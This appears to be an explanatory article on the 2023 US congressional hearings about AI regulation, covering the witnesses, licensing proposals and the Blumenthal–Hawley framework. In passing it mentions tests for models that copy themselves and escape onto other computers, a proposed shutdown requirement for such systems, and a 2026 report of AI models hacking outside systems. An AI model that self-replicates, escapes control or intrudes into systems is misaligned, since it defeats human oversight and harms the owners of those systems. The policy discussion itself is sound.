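# The US congressional hearings on artificial intelligence in 2023

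## Which congressional committees held hearings on AI in 2023, and what did they hear?

In 2023, US congressional committees held more than thirty hearings on artificial intelligence. The hearings followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Members of Congress wanted to know what such systems could do and whether the systems required new laws.

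At a hearing, which is normally public, a congressional committee takes testimony from witnesses and questions them. The chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the subject and invites most of the witnesses. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority, usually names at least one. Each witness submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and then answers questions from members in turn. Members may send more questions afterwards, and the answers go into a printed record that can take a year or two to appear.

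A hearing does not make law. A member must introduce a bill, a committee must approve it, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Most bills stall at one of these steps. In the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House, so an AI law needed support from both parties. Any bill that had not passed by the end of that Congress lapsed.

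Members kept comparing AI with social media and bringing up Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. It is unclear whether this protection covers chatbots, because a chatbot composes its own sentences. From about 2017 Congress repeatedly questioned the heads of the big platforms about privacy, election interference and harm to children, but passed very little legislation. Many members concluded that they had to act sooner on AI. At a September hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, called it "annoying" to be taking up AI while data privacy was still unsettled, according to the hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial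 Intelligence* (2025). Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's ranking member, drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history. He argued that Congress left the internet largely alone in the 1990s, and the country got the most successful internet companies in the world.

### The count and the calendar

The usual figure for the number of hearings is nearly three dozen across both chambers. It comes from *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a client alert by the law firm Covington dated 20 October. The firm counted hearings since January on "AI-related topics", a broad category that includes one hearing on technology for border protection and another on the general technology race with China. The figure therefore shows how widely interest had spread better than it shows how often members considered rules for AI. It also omits the hearings that committees held in November and December.

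These are the main hearings on how the government should use or regulate AI:

| Date (2023) | Committee | Witnesses | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Alexandra Reeve Givens, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Jason Matheny | Risks and opportunities |
| 8 March | House Oversight subcommittee on information technology | Eric Schmidt, Aleksander Mądry, Merve Hickok, Scott Crowder | Readiness for advances in AI |
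| 16 May | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Sam Altman, Gary Marcus, Christina Montgomery | Rules for AI |
| 16 May | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Richard Eppink, Taka Ariga, Lynne Parker, Daniel Ho, Jacob Siegel | AI in government |
| 22 June | House Science, Space, and Technology | Jason Matheny, Shahin Farshchi, Clement Delangue, Rumman Chowdhury, Dewey Murdick | Innovation and the national interest |
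| 25 July | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Principles for regulation |
| 12 September | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Brad Smith, William Dally, Woodrow Hartzog | Legislation on AI |
| 12 September | Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection | Victoria Espinel, Ramayya Krishnan, Sam Gregory, Rob Strayer | Transparency |
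| 18 October | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on data and commerce | Victoria Espinel, Amba Kak, Jon Leibowitz, Raffi Krikorian, Clark Gregg | Data privacy |

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property asked whether inventions made with AI should be patentable and who would count as the inventor. In July, it held a hearing on AI and copyright.

### Homeland Security and House Oversight

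The Senate Homeland Security hearing in March began with a dispute over a witness. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in as ranking member, wanted the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Gary Peters of Michigan, the Democratic chairman, said his staff had asked the Republicans for a name for a month and received Peterson's at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. He said every witness had to interview with staff beforehand and appear in person. Johnson replied that the majority had no right to vet the minority's witness and announced that no Republicans would attend. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) nonetheless lists Rick Scott of Florida as present. Peterson's testimony was entered into the record in writing. He wanted Congress to outlaw fake digital likenesses of living people, an idea that senators of both parties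 took up later in the year.

Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave the most concrete example of harm. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud had wrongly flagged up to 40,000 people's claims. The state garnished wages and emptied bank accounts, and years later it paid its victims millions of dollars. Givens asked for a law requiring companies to analyse and document how a system works before they use it in a high-risk setting such as hiring or benefits. Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, wanted Congress to require testing, limits on the use of personal data and human supervision, and to apply the rules to private companies as well as agencies.

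Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, was more worried about weapons. He proposed that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for. He also told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the potential for misuse was a reason to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models", which means publishing them so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that open sourcing was one way to get transparency. Neither pursued the point, but it came up again in June with a witness whose business depended on how it was resolved.

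On the same day in March, Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, warned the government at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing against leaving the direction of AI to large technology companies. He said few companies could afford to build the models that everyone else would come to rely on. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put more emphasis on staying ahead of China, while Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that the country lacked the safeguards it needed.

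Peters held his second hearing on 16 May, the day Altman appeared before the Judiciary subcommittee, and it drew far less attention. It was about the government's own use of AI. Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, described a long lawsuit over a formula the state had used to cut support for adults with developmental disabilities. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, argued that agencies could not govern AI without hiring people who understood it. Siegel, a journalist, feared that officials would use AI to police speech.

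### House Science

Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, opened his hearing by saying that nine of the world's top ten universities by number of AI papers published were Chinese, and that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. He asked the panel how Congress could support innovation so that it served the national interest, and he wanted safeguards "without overregulation". Zoe Lofgren of California, the ranking member, thought regulation might be necessary but put research and training first.

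Matheny testified here too, with a longer list than in March. His argument for safety rules was commercial: a serious AI accident could cost the United States its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records several specific proposals from him:

- Developers would assess risks before training very large models, and test the models before release.
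- Companies would report very large training runs, for example those of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- Federal contracts would oblige cloud providers to check who their customers were before those customers trained large models.
- The government would fund research into controls built into AI chips, which could stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards.

The reporting threshold had a future. President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed that October, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations.

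Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, argued for openness. Users had shared more than 200,000 open models on its site. He said that most recent progress in AI had come from published research and free software, and that open models let small companies compete and let academics and charities inspect systems they would otherwise have to take on trust. Hugging Face had an obvious stake in openness, as did Farshchi, the witness beside him, whose venture capital firm, Lux Capital, had led the company's latest funding round. Farshchi complained about concentration in the industry. He said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on using the investors' own computers. He asked Congress to fund a National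 AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. In January 2026, Obernolte was still promoting a bill to write the resource into law (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*).

Lucas then asked whether rules should cover particular uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation sets standards for self-driving cars, or restrict the technology more broadly. The panel divided. Delangue compared AI with software and said that government should regulate the final use. Matheny answered that with the largest general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so the testing had to happen before training or release. This is a weakness of regulating by use, because a rule about lending or driving covers only lenders and carmakers, and not a model that someone else could use to write malicious code. Releasing models openly makes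 the problem worse, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Delangue would reply that outsiders find more faults in a model they can examine. The hearing produced no evidence that could settle whether this benefit outweighs the risk.

The members also argued about licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release certain models. Murdick, who directed a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that licensing AI software would probably require Congress to update the powers of existing agencies and might require a new one. Lofgren doubted that Congress knew enough to design such a regime, and feared that it or the agencies would make mistakes. She preferred registration, under which developers would tell the government what they were doing without waiting for its consent. Chowdhury, a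 former head of machine-learning accountability at Twitter, suggested requiring licences only for products above a certain scale of impact, so that students could go on experimenting. In her opening statement she had asked for legal protection for red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its flaws, because researchers who did this risked being sued. (The committee met on 22 June, although Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, gives the month as July.)

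Murdick also partly disputed the chairman's premise. He told the committee that China was a serious rival but, according to Hendrix, added that its leaders were holding back the deployment of large language models because they feared losing control over what people could read. He concluded that fear of China should not deter Congress from overseeing the industry.

### Senate Commerce

The Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection held a hearing on 12 September, the day before the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums. John Hickenlooper of Colorado chaired the hearing on transparency, which covered what companies should have to disclose about their AI systems and to whom.

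Two of the four witnesses spoke for trade associations, and they disagreed about whether Congress should act. Espinel led BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. She told the senators not to wait and to require companies that build or use AI for high-risk decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan, to run a risk management programme, carry out an impact assessment every year and certify publicly that they had done both. An impact assessment is a written review of what a system is for, what data went into it, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. Strayer, of the Information Technology Industry Council, wanted Congress first to work out which harms existing laws on fraud and civil rights covered, and to wait for international technical standards. He warned that developers could move abroad to escape stifling rules.

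Cruz agreed with Strayer's order of business and went further, opposing licensing, a new agency and mandatory impact assessments in a written statement that urged his colleagues to "pause before we regulate". His follow-up questions to Espinel compared her proposal with the environmental reviews that federal law requires for large projects, which he said averaged more than 600 pages and four and a half years. Espinel told the Senate Commerce Committee that a statute could limit the assessment to a short list of topics, and that the company's own staff would carry it out. This would lower the cost, which was Cruz's concern, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of itself.

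Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Congress to require standard documentation of the data behind each model, like a nutrition label. An independent auditor could verify this documentation, as auditors do with financial statements. For high-stakes uses such as health care and criminal justice, he wanted a report on the model's performance as well. He also proposed a national response team to record AI failures and share fixes, modeled on the one the government set up after a computer worm spread across the early internet in 1988.

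Krishnan also proposed requiring a watermark, a signal that software can detect, in the output of every model that generates content, open or closed, along with a tool to detect it. Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, supported labels but told senators that people can easily remove visible watermarks and that a record of where a video came from does not make the video true. He also worried about surveillance. He thought a label should show how someone made an image but should not have to reveal who made it, since an authoritarian government could use that information to find a journalist. For material made without AI, he thought any such record should be voluntary. He reported that people were already dismissing genuine footage as fake and that reporters often lacked the tools to prove otherwise, which labelling rules for AI companies would not fix.

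Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the full committee, asked the panel who should be in charge of the response to deepfakes, realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Nobody asked for a new regulator. Gregory mentioned the Federal Trade Commission, Krishnan pointed to Congress, and Strayer named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards.

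### Energy and Commerce, and the pull of jurisdiction

On 18 October, the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee considered AI alongside its unfinished work on data privacy. The full committee had approved a national data privacy bill in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it. Leibowitz, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, urged members to try again. Kak, of the AI Now Institute, argued that limits on what data companies may collect would also restrain how they build AI. Gregg, an actor, spoke about the copying of performers' faces and voices. The obstacle to a privacy law was a longstanding disagreement among members about whether it should override stricter state laws such as California's.

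Each chamber's rules divide subjects among its committees, which ask about the subjects they oversee and normally receive the bills on them. House Science oversees research agencies and technical standards, so Lucas asked about laboratories and Chinese rivals. Senate Commerce handles consumer protection, which made disclosure its natural topic. Energy and Commerce handles many of the same subjects in the House and also had its privacy bill to revive. Peters's committee supervises the management of federal agencies, so it heard about benefit formulas and procurement.

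Witnesses adapted their proposals to the committee they were addressing. Matheny, for example, proposed eight actions to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, most of them about security, including cyber defence, intelligence on foreign developers and protection against engineered diseases. Three months later, though his view of the risks had hardly changed, he gave the House Science Committee five actions that he described as within its jurisdiction, starting with research programmes and prizes.

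Because the committees divided the work this way, only the Judiciary subcommittee examined licensing at length. The head of OpenAI had asked for it at a hearing there in May. Licensing also came up at the Science committee, whose strength was research, and at Commerce, where Cruz rejected it in writing and the spoken discussion stayed on disclosure.

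## What rules did witnesses propose to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May and July 2023?

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the 16 May hearing by playing a recording in a cloned version of his voice, which warned of "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". He then told the room that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio and that ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

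Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Thirteen senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". But the two companies that testified wanted quite different regulation.

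### Three proposals in May

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for licensing. He explained this most clearly when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to propose two or three reforms. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the models met the standards.

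In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman had asked for looser "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for companies to comply. Registration, which Zoe Lofgren preferred at the House Science hearing in June, would not let an agency refuse permission.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, said current AI systems were unreliable. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He first proposed a safety review before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's. A drug company must show that a new drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it, and Marcus wanted AI developers to make a similar case to outside scientists before releasing a product to 100 million people. He also wanted public money for research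 into trustworthy AI, and an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them. He thought the agency should probably have Cabinet rank.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial tests a particular treatment for a particular disease, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. A reviewer cannot test every use. To deal with this, Marcus proposed continuing to check products after release and letting them reach a million or ten million people before a billion.

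Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for precision regulation, which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define which uses were high-risk and apply the strictest rules to those. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and, for high-risk uses, test their systems for bias and other harms. She pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted uses by risk and banned a few outright. Kennedy found this too general and kept interrupting to ask which rules she meant. Montgomery was more concrete later, when she told Hawley that companies are already responsible for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether a person or a program made the decision.

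### Graham's questions about an agency

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked the witnesses whether AI tools should require a licence, just as building a nuclear power plant requires one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them. Marcus also wanted an agency. Montgomery did not think one was necessary, and when Graham asked her about licences, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham told her he could not understand how the most transformative technology ever might not need an agency.

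Montgomery did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress set up a new regulator, when existing regulators had said they could already act on AI in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, which weakened her argument, because strengthening the existing regulators would also require Congress to pass a law.

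Questioned by Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, she went a little further and accepted that an agency might be useful, though she still wanted it to regulate uses of AI. Booker observed that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency for AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said. He then asked whether Congress should try to work out the right one. She replied that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate the uses of AI and to understand new risks, and ended with "So, yes."

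Even supporters of an agency saw dangers in it. Altman worried that it could slow American companies while China advanced, and that OpenAI could afford to follow rules that a start-up could not. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator and the rules do little except keep out small competitors. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, said the companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked its own scientific expertise.

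Hawley thought regulatory agencies were usually captured by the companies they oversee, and suggested that Congress instead create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but said that they can last a decade and that existing law does not cover some harms, such as misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself. By July he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to keep AI companies from using Section 230 as a defence.

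Hawley also asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he cared more about holding back wide release until developers could show their products were safe. Altman rejected a fixed-length pause and wanted safety standards that a model must meet. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

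### Which models would need a licence?

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any licensing law would have to define what it covers. Altman suggested two ways to do this.

Altman said the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was to set a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Developers can estimate this in advance, so they would know before training whether they needed a licence. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, and Altman accepted that the threshold would have to change. In June, Jason Matheny of RAND proposed a threshold of this kind, 10²⁶ operations, to the House Science Committee.

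Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to apply but more accurate. The law would list abilities, and any model that had one would need a licence. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named the ability to influence a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

His first example would have been hard to write into law. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which chatbots with opinions changed their users' views. If that counts as influence, the threshold would have covered models already on sale, which Altman did not intend. Developers also cannot test a model's capabilities until they have at least partly trained it, so an agency licensing the training itself would have to rely on a forecast. One solution is to use compute to decide which models developers must test, then use the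 test results to decide which ones they may release.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a broad technology. She also noted that Congress could require labels on fake images without licensing anybody. Altman agreed. He said licensing was for what models might do later, as the industry moved towards artificial general intelligence (systems that match people at most kinds of thinking), rather than for what they could do in 2023. His licence would therefore have done little about the election lies, cloned voices and job losses that senators had discussed that morning. He supported separate rules for some of these, including labels on generated images.

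Hirono also had doubts about precision regulation. She told Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a regulator could separate the two by looking at uses.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Only five senators attended the hearing on 25 July, which covered a more alarming subject. Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, said his company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Amodei said that current models could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years (Senate Judiciary Committee, second *Oversight of A.I.* volume, 2024).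 In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he specified that this would happen if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place, a condition he left out of his opening remarks.

Amodei based the forecast on the pace of progress. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient annually. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. This growth is a good reason to expect better models, but it does not show which skills they will gain. For biology, Amodei relied on his company's study, which he described only in outline, and he offered senators a private briefing.

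*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) cites an exercise from outside the industry in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got worrying answers from chatbots within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots, so it could not measure how much difference the chatbots made.

Safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 partly support Amodei's forecast. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established that the model could. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help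 a novice cause severe biological harm. The timing fits what Amodei told the senators, but neither company reported that its model filled in every missing step. The absence of an attack would not refute the forecast, because it assumed no safeguards and both companies added them.

Amodei made three recommendations:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on company servers, which thieves could copy.
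- New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside organisations and by the government's own national security experts.
- Congress should pay for research into how to test AI, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the proposed National AI Research Resource.

Amodei considered the research essential because the science of testing was so young. He said that if nobody can measure a danger, the whole regulatory apparatus becomes "a rubber stamp". In writing, he also asked for tests at regular points during training, which would ease the timing problem with capability thresholds. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

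Hawley was more interested in who owned Anthropic. He asked about Google's stake, which Amodei guessed was in the "low double digits" as a percentage. Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10 per cent, which Amodei called broadly correct. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. Hawley then asked whether Google would build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at the time, but would not speak for the future.

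Hawley feared that Google would use such a system to hold people's attention and sell them things, however ethical its maker tried to be. None of Amodei's three recommendations addressed this, and a model that passes every safety test can still strengthen an already very powerful company.

### Bengio's licences and Russell's recalls

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, said that he and his fellow winners had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability. He now thought it could be a few years or a few decades away. He gave the senators four factors that determine how much harm an AI system can do, each of which a government could try to control:

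- access, meaning who can use a powerful system and under what duties
- alignment, meaning whether the system acts as its operators intend and in line with human values
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data
- scope of action, meaning what the system can affect, either through people or directly, for example over the internet

Altman's thresholds dealt mostly with the third of these, intellectual power. Bengio's list also suggests regulating other things, such as who may use a model or whether it can act on the internet unsupervised. He called for licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks. On his website he went further, writing of "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe". He told the subcommittee that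 good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but did not explain how he calculated this. Because some people would ignore any rule, he also wanted several secure non-profit laboratories, run with allied countries, to work on defences.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and an agency, and proposed rules that Congress could adopt sooner. He said that people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He also called for every system to have a shutdown mechanism, which its provider must activate if the system copies itself or breaks into other computers. He said the government should take systems off the market if they break the rules, whether by defaming a real person or helping terrorists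 build biological weapons.

Russell said it would be "no excuse" for developers to object that language models have no notion of truth and cannot reliably avoid such behaviour. If a company had to keep its product off the market until it could prove the fault would never recur, it might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to find out how its systems work. He thought this incentive would move far more money into safety than any government agency could spend.

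As Russell stated it, though, the rule was extremely strict. He listed several false accusations that ChatGPT had made against real people, so the rule would presumably have removed the world's most popular chatbot from sale. Blumenthal noted that many consumers ignore recalls. Developers also cannot effectively recall openly published models or, as Amodei pointed out, cut off users who misuse them. Bengio wanted the government to prevent further open releases of the largest models, although he had been a lifelong advocate of open source and still favoured it for the great majority of software.

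### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July, four days before this hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and have outsiders do some of the testing, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images.

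Blumenthal praised the announcement as a start but complained that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable". For example, he said, Anthropic had spent months red teaming with leading biosecurity experts, while another company had reportedly given the same job to graduate students, yet both could say that they had tested their models. Russell objected to the wording, writing that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

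Amodei, whose company had signed the commitments, wanted Congress to make the tests compulsory and to require models to pass them. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and Russell said it was not.

### What the six witnesses agreed on

| Witness | Licences | New agency | Main check on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes | Tests for dangerous capabilities, independent audits |
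| Marcus | Yes | Yes, probably of Cabinet rank | Safety review by outside scientists, recalls |
| Montgomery | Potentially, for some tools | No at first, then a qualified yes | Impact assessments for high-risk uses |
| Amodei | Did not ask for them | No preference, but suggested NIST | Compulsory safety tests before release |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Duties to evaluate harm, independent audits |
| Russell | Yes, for providers | Yes | Basic safety rules, shutdown, recalls |

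All six witnesses wanted Congress to legislate, and all wanted companies to disclose more about their systems and assess them for harm. None opposed letting injured people sue. They disagreed mainly over whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a general-purpose model before anyone had put it to a particular use. Montgomery mostly thought it should not, and the other five thought it should. Amodei is counted among the five because a compulsory test that a model must pass works much like a licence, even if the law doesn't call it one.

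The witnesses agreed partly because of who was invited. Neither panel included a company that depended on openly published models, such as Hugging Face, or a witness who thought existing law was enough. Robert Strayer came close to that view at the Senate Commerce hearing in September, and some Republican senators supported it.

No one said which test a model should have to take, or what score should keep it off the market. Altman promised to send Kennedy details of his tests, and Amodei said the science of testing was in its infancy. Bengio argued that this uncertainty was a reason to have an agency. He said Congress could not put all the rules in a statute because nobody knew what they should be in one, two or three years.

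## What did Senators Blumenthal and Hawley propose in September 2023, and what became of it?

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework of about 500 words for a law that would require companies to get a licence to develop the most capable AI models. Blumenthal said he could tie its proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington.

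### The five parts

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, begins with licensing. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's plan to license the most capable models with Montgomery's emphasis on risky uses.

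To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and run programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents in which a model did harm. The oversight body could audit applicants. It would also track AI's technical progress and its effects on the economy, including employment. The senators, both former state attorneys general, wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too.

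The other four parts were shorter:

- **Legal accountability.** The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. It would also directly ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights.
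- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or otherwise mark them by technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.
- **Consumers and children.** Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human to review the decision. Consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data, and there would be "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

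Blumenthal and Hawley left out much of what a statute would need. They did not define "sophisticated" or set a compute threshold. They did not say who would appoint the oversight body, what tests a model had to take or what penalties a company might face. They used "licensing" in the heading but wrote underneath that companies should "register". They also never said whether the body could refuse or withdraw a licence or block a model, and without those powers the scheme would be little more than registration.

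### A company about to train a model like GPT-4

The gaps are easier to see in an example. Suppose that a company is about to train a general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4.

1. The company registers, describes the model and shows that it has the four programmes. The oversight body may audit it. The framework does not settle whether the company can start training while it waits for an answer.
2. Before release, the company tests the model and finds that it gives useful help to somebody trying to make a dangerous virus. The company has now done the required testing. The senators did not specify which results should keep a model off the market, or who would decide.
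3. If the model goes on sale, the company discloses its limitations and gives independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.
4. A bank uses the model to assess loan applications. The bank has to tell applicants so, and a rejected applicant can ask for a person to look at the case.
5. The model turns out to discriminate against some applicants. The company reports the incident, and the victims can sue.

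The later steps are fairly clear because they resemble existing consumer law. Most of the uncertainty is in the first two, which make this a licensing scheme.

### The hearing on 12 September

Four days after publishing the framework, the senators held a hearing on it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called it "a very strong and positive step in the right direction". He told the subcommittee that licensing was essential for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, but that a single agency could not deal with everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them. According to the printed record from the Senate Judiciary Committee, he wanted rules for three layers of technology: the most powerful models, the applications that use them in high-risk situations, and the data centres where both run.

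The data centres were Smith's main addition. He wanted them to meet security requirements, and he wanted cloud providers to know who their customers were, as banks must. AI that controlled something like an electrical grid would need a safety brake, which he compared to the circuit breaker in a house. He also suggested linking these rules to export controls. The government might let Nvidia sell chips to a country it had doubts about if the chips went to a trusted company's licensed data centre and the company barred certain uses. This would give the government a place to enforce its rules, since a data centre is much harder to hide than a file. It would also suit Microsoft, which is one of the world's largest cloud providers and was OpenAI's main investor.

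William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, accepted that high-risk uses might need licences. But he thought governments could control the use of a model far better than its creation. The parameters of even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive, he said, and developers could train one in any country. He also argued that no country controls a "chokepoint" in AI. If Nvidia could not sell its chips abroad, he said, customers would buy from other companies, programmers would write their software for the new chips, and the United States would lose its lead.

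Nvidia had an obvious interest in this argument, which is stronger for copying a model than for training one. Anyone can carry a finished model across a border, but training one of the largest models requires thousands of advanced chips, which few companies could supply. Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation, where export controls have worked imperfectly but were still worth having. Smith said that a company should sometimes turn down a sale even if a competitor would make it.

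Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as "science fiction". He said a model only produces an output, so people can prevent serious harm by putting a human between that output and anything dangerous. This works only as long as companies keep a human there. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked into outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

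Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of what Congress was discussing amounted to "half measures". By this he meant steps that are necessary but not sufficient, and that give people the illusion that the law has dealt with a problem while the incentives behind it stay the same. Disclosure can show that a system is harmful without obliging anyone to stop using it. Companies can turn audits and assessments into box-ticking, and a company that passes can carry on with a harmful business. He pointed out that even removing bias may not help, because a surveillance system that works equally well on everybody is a more effective tool for controlling everybody.

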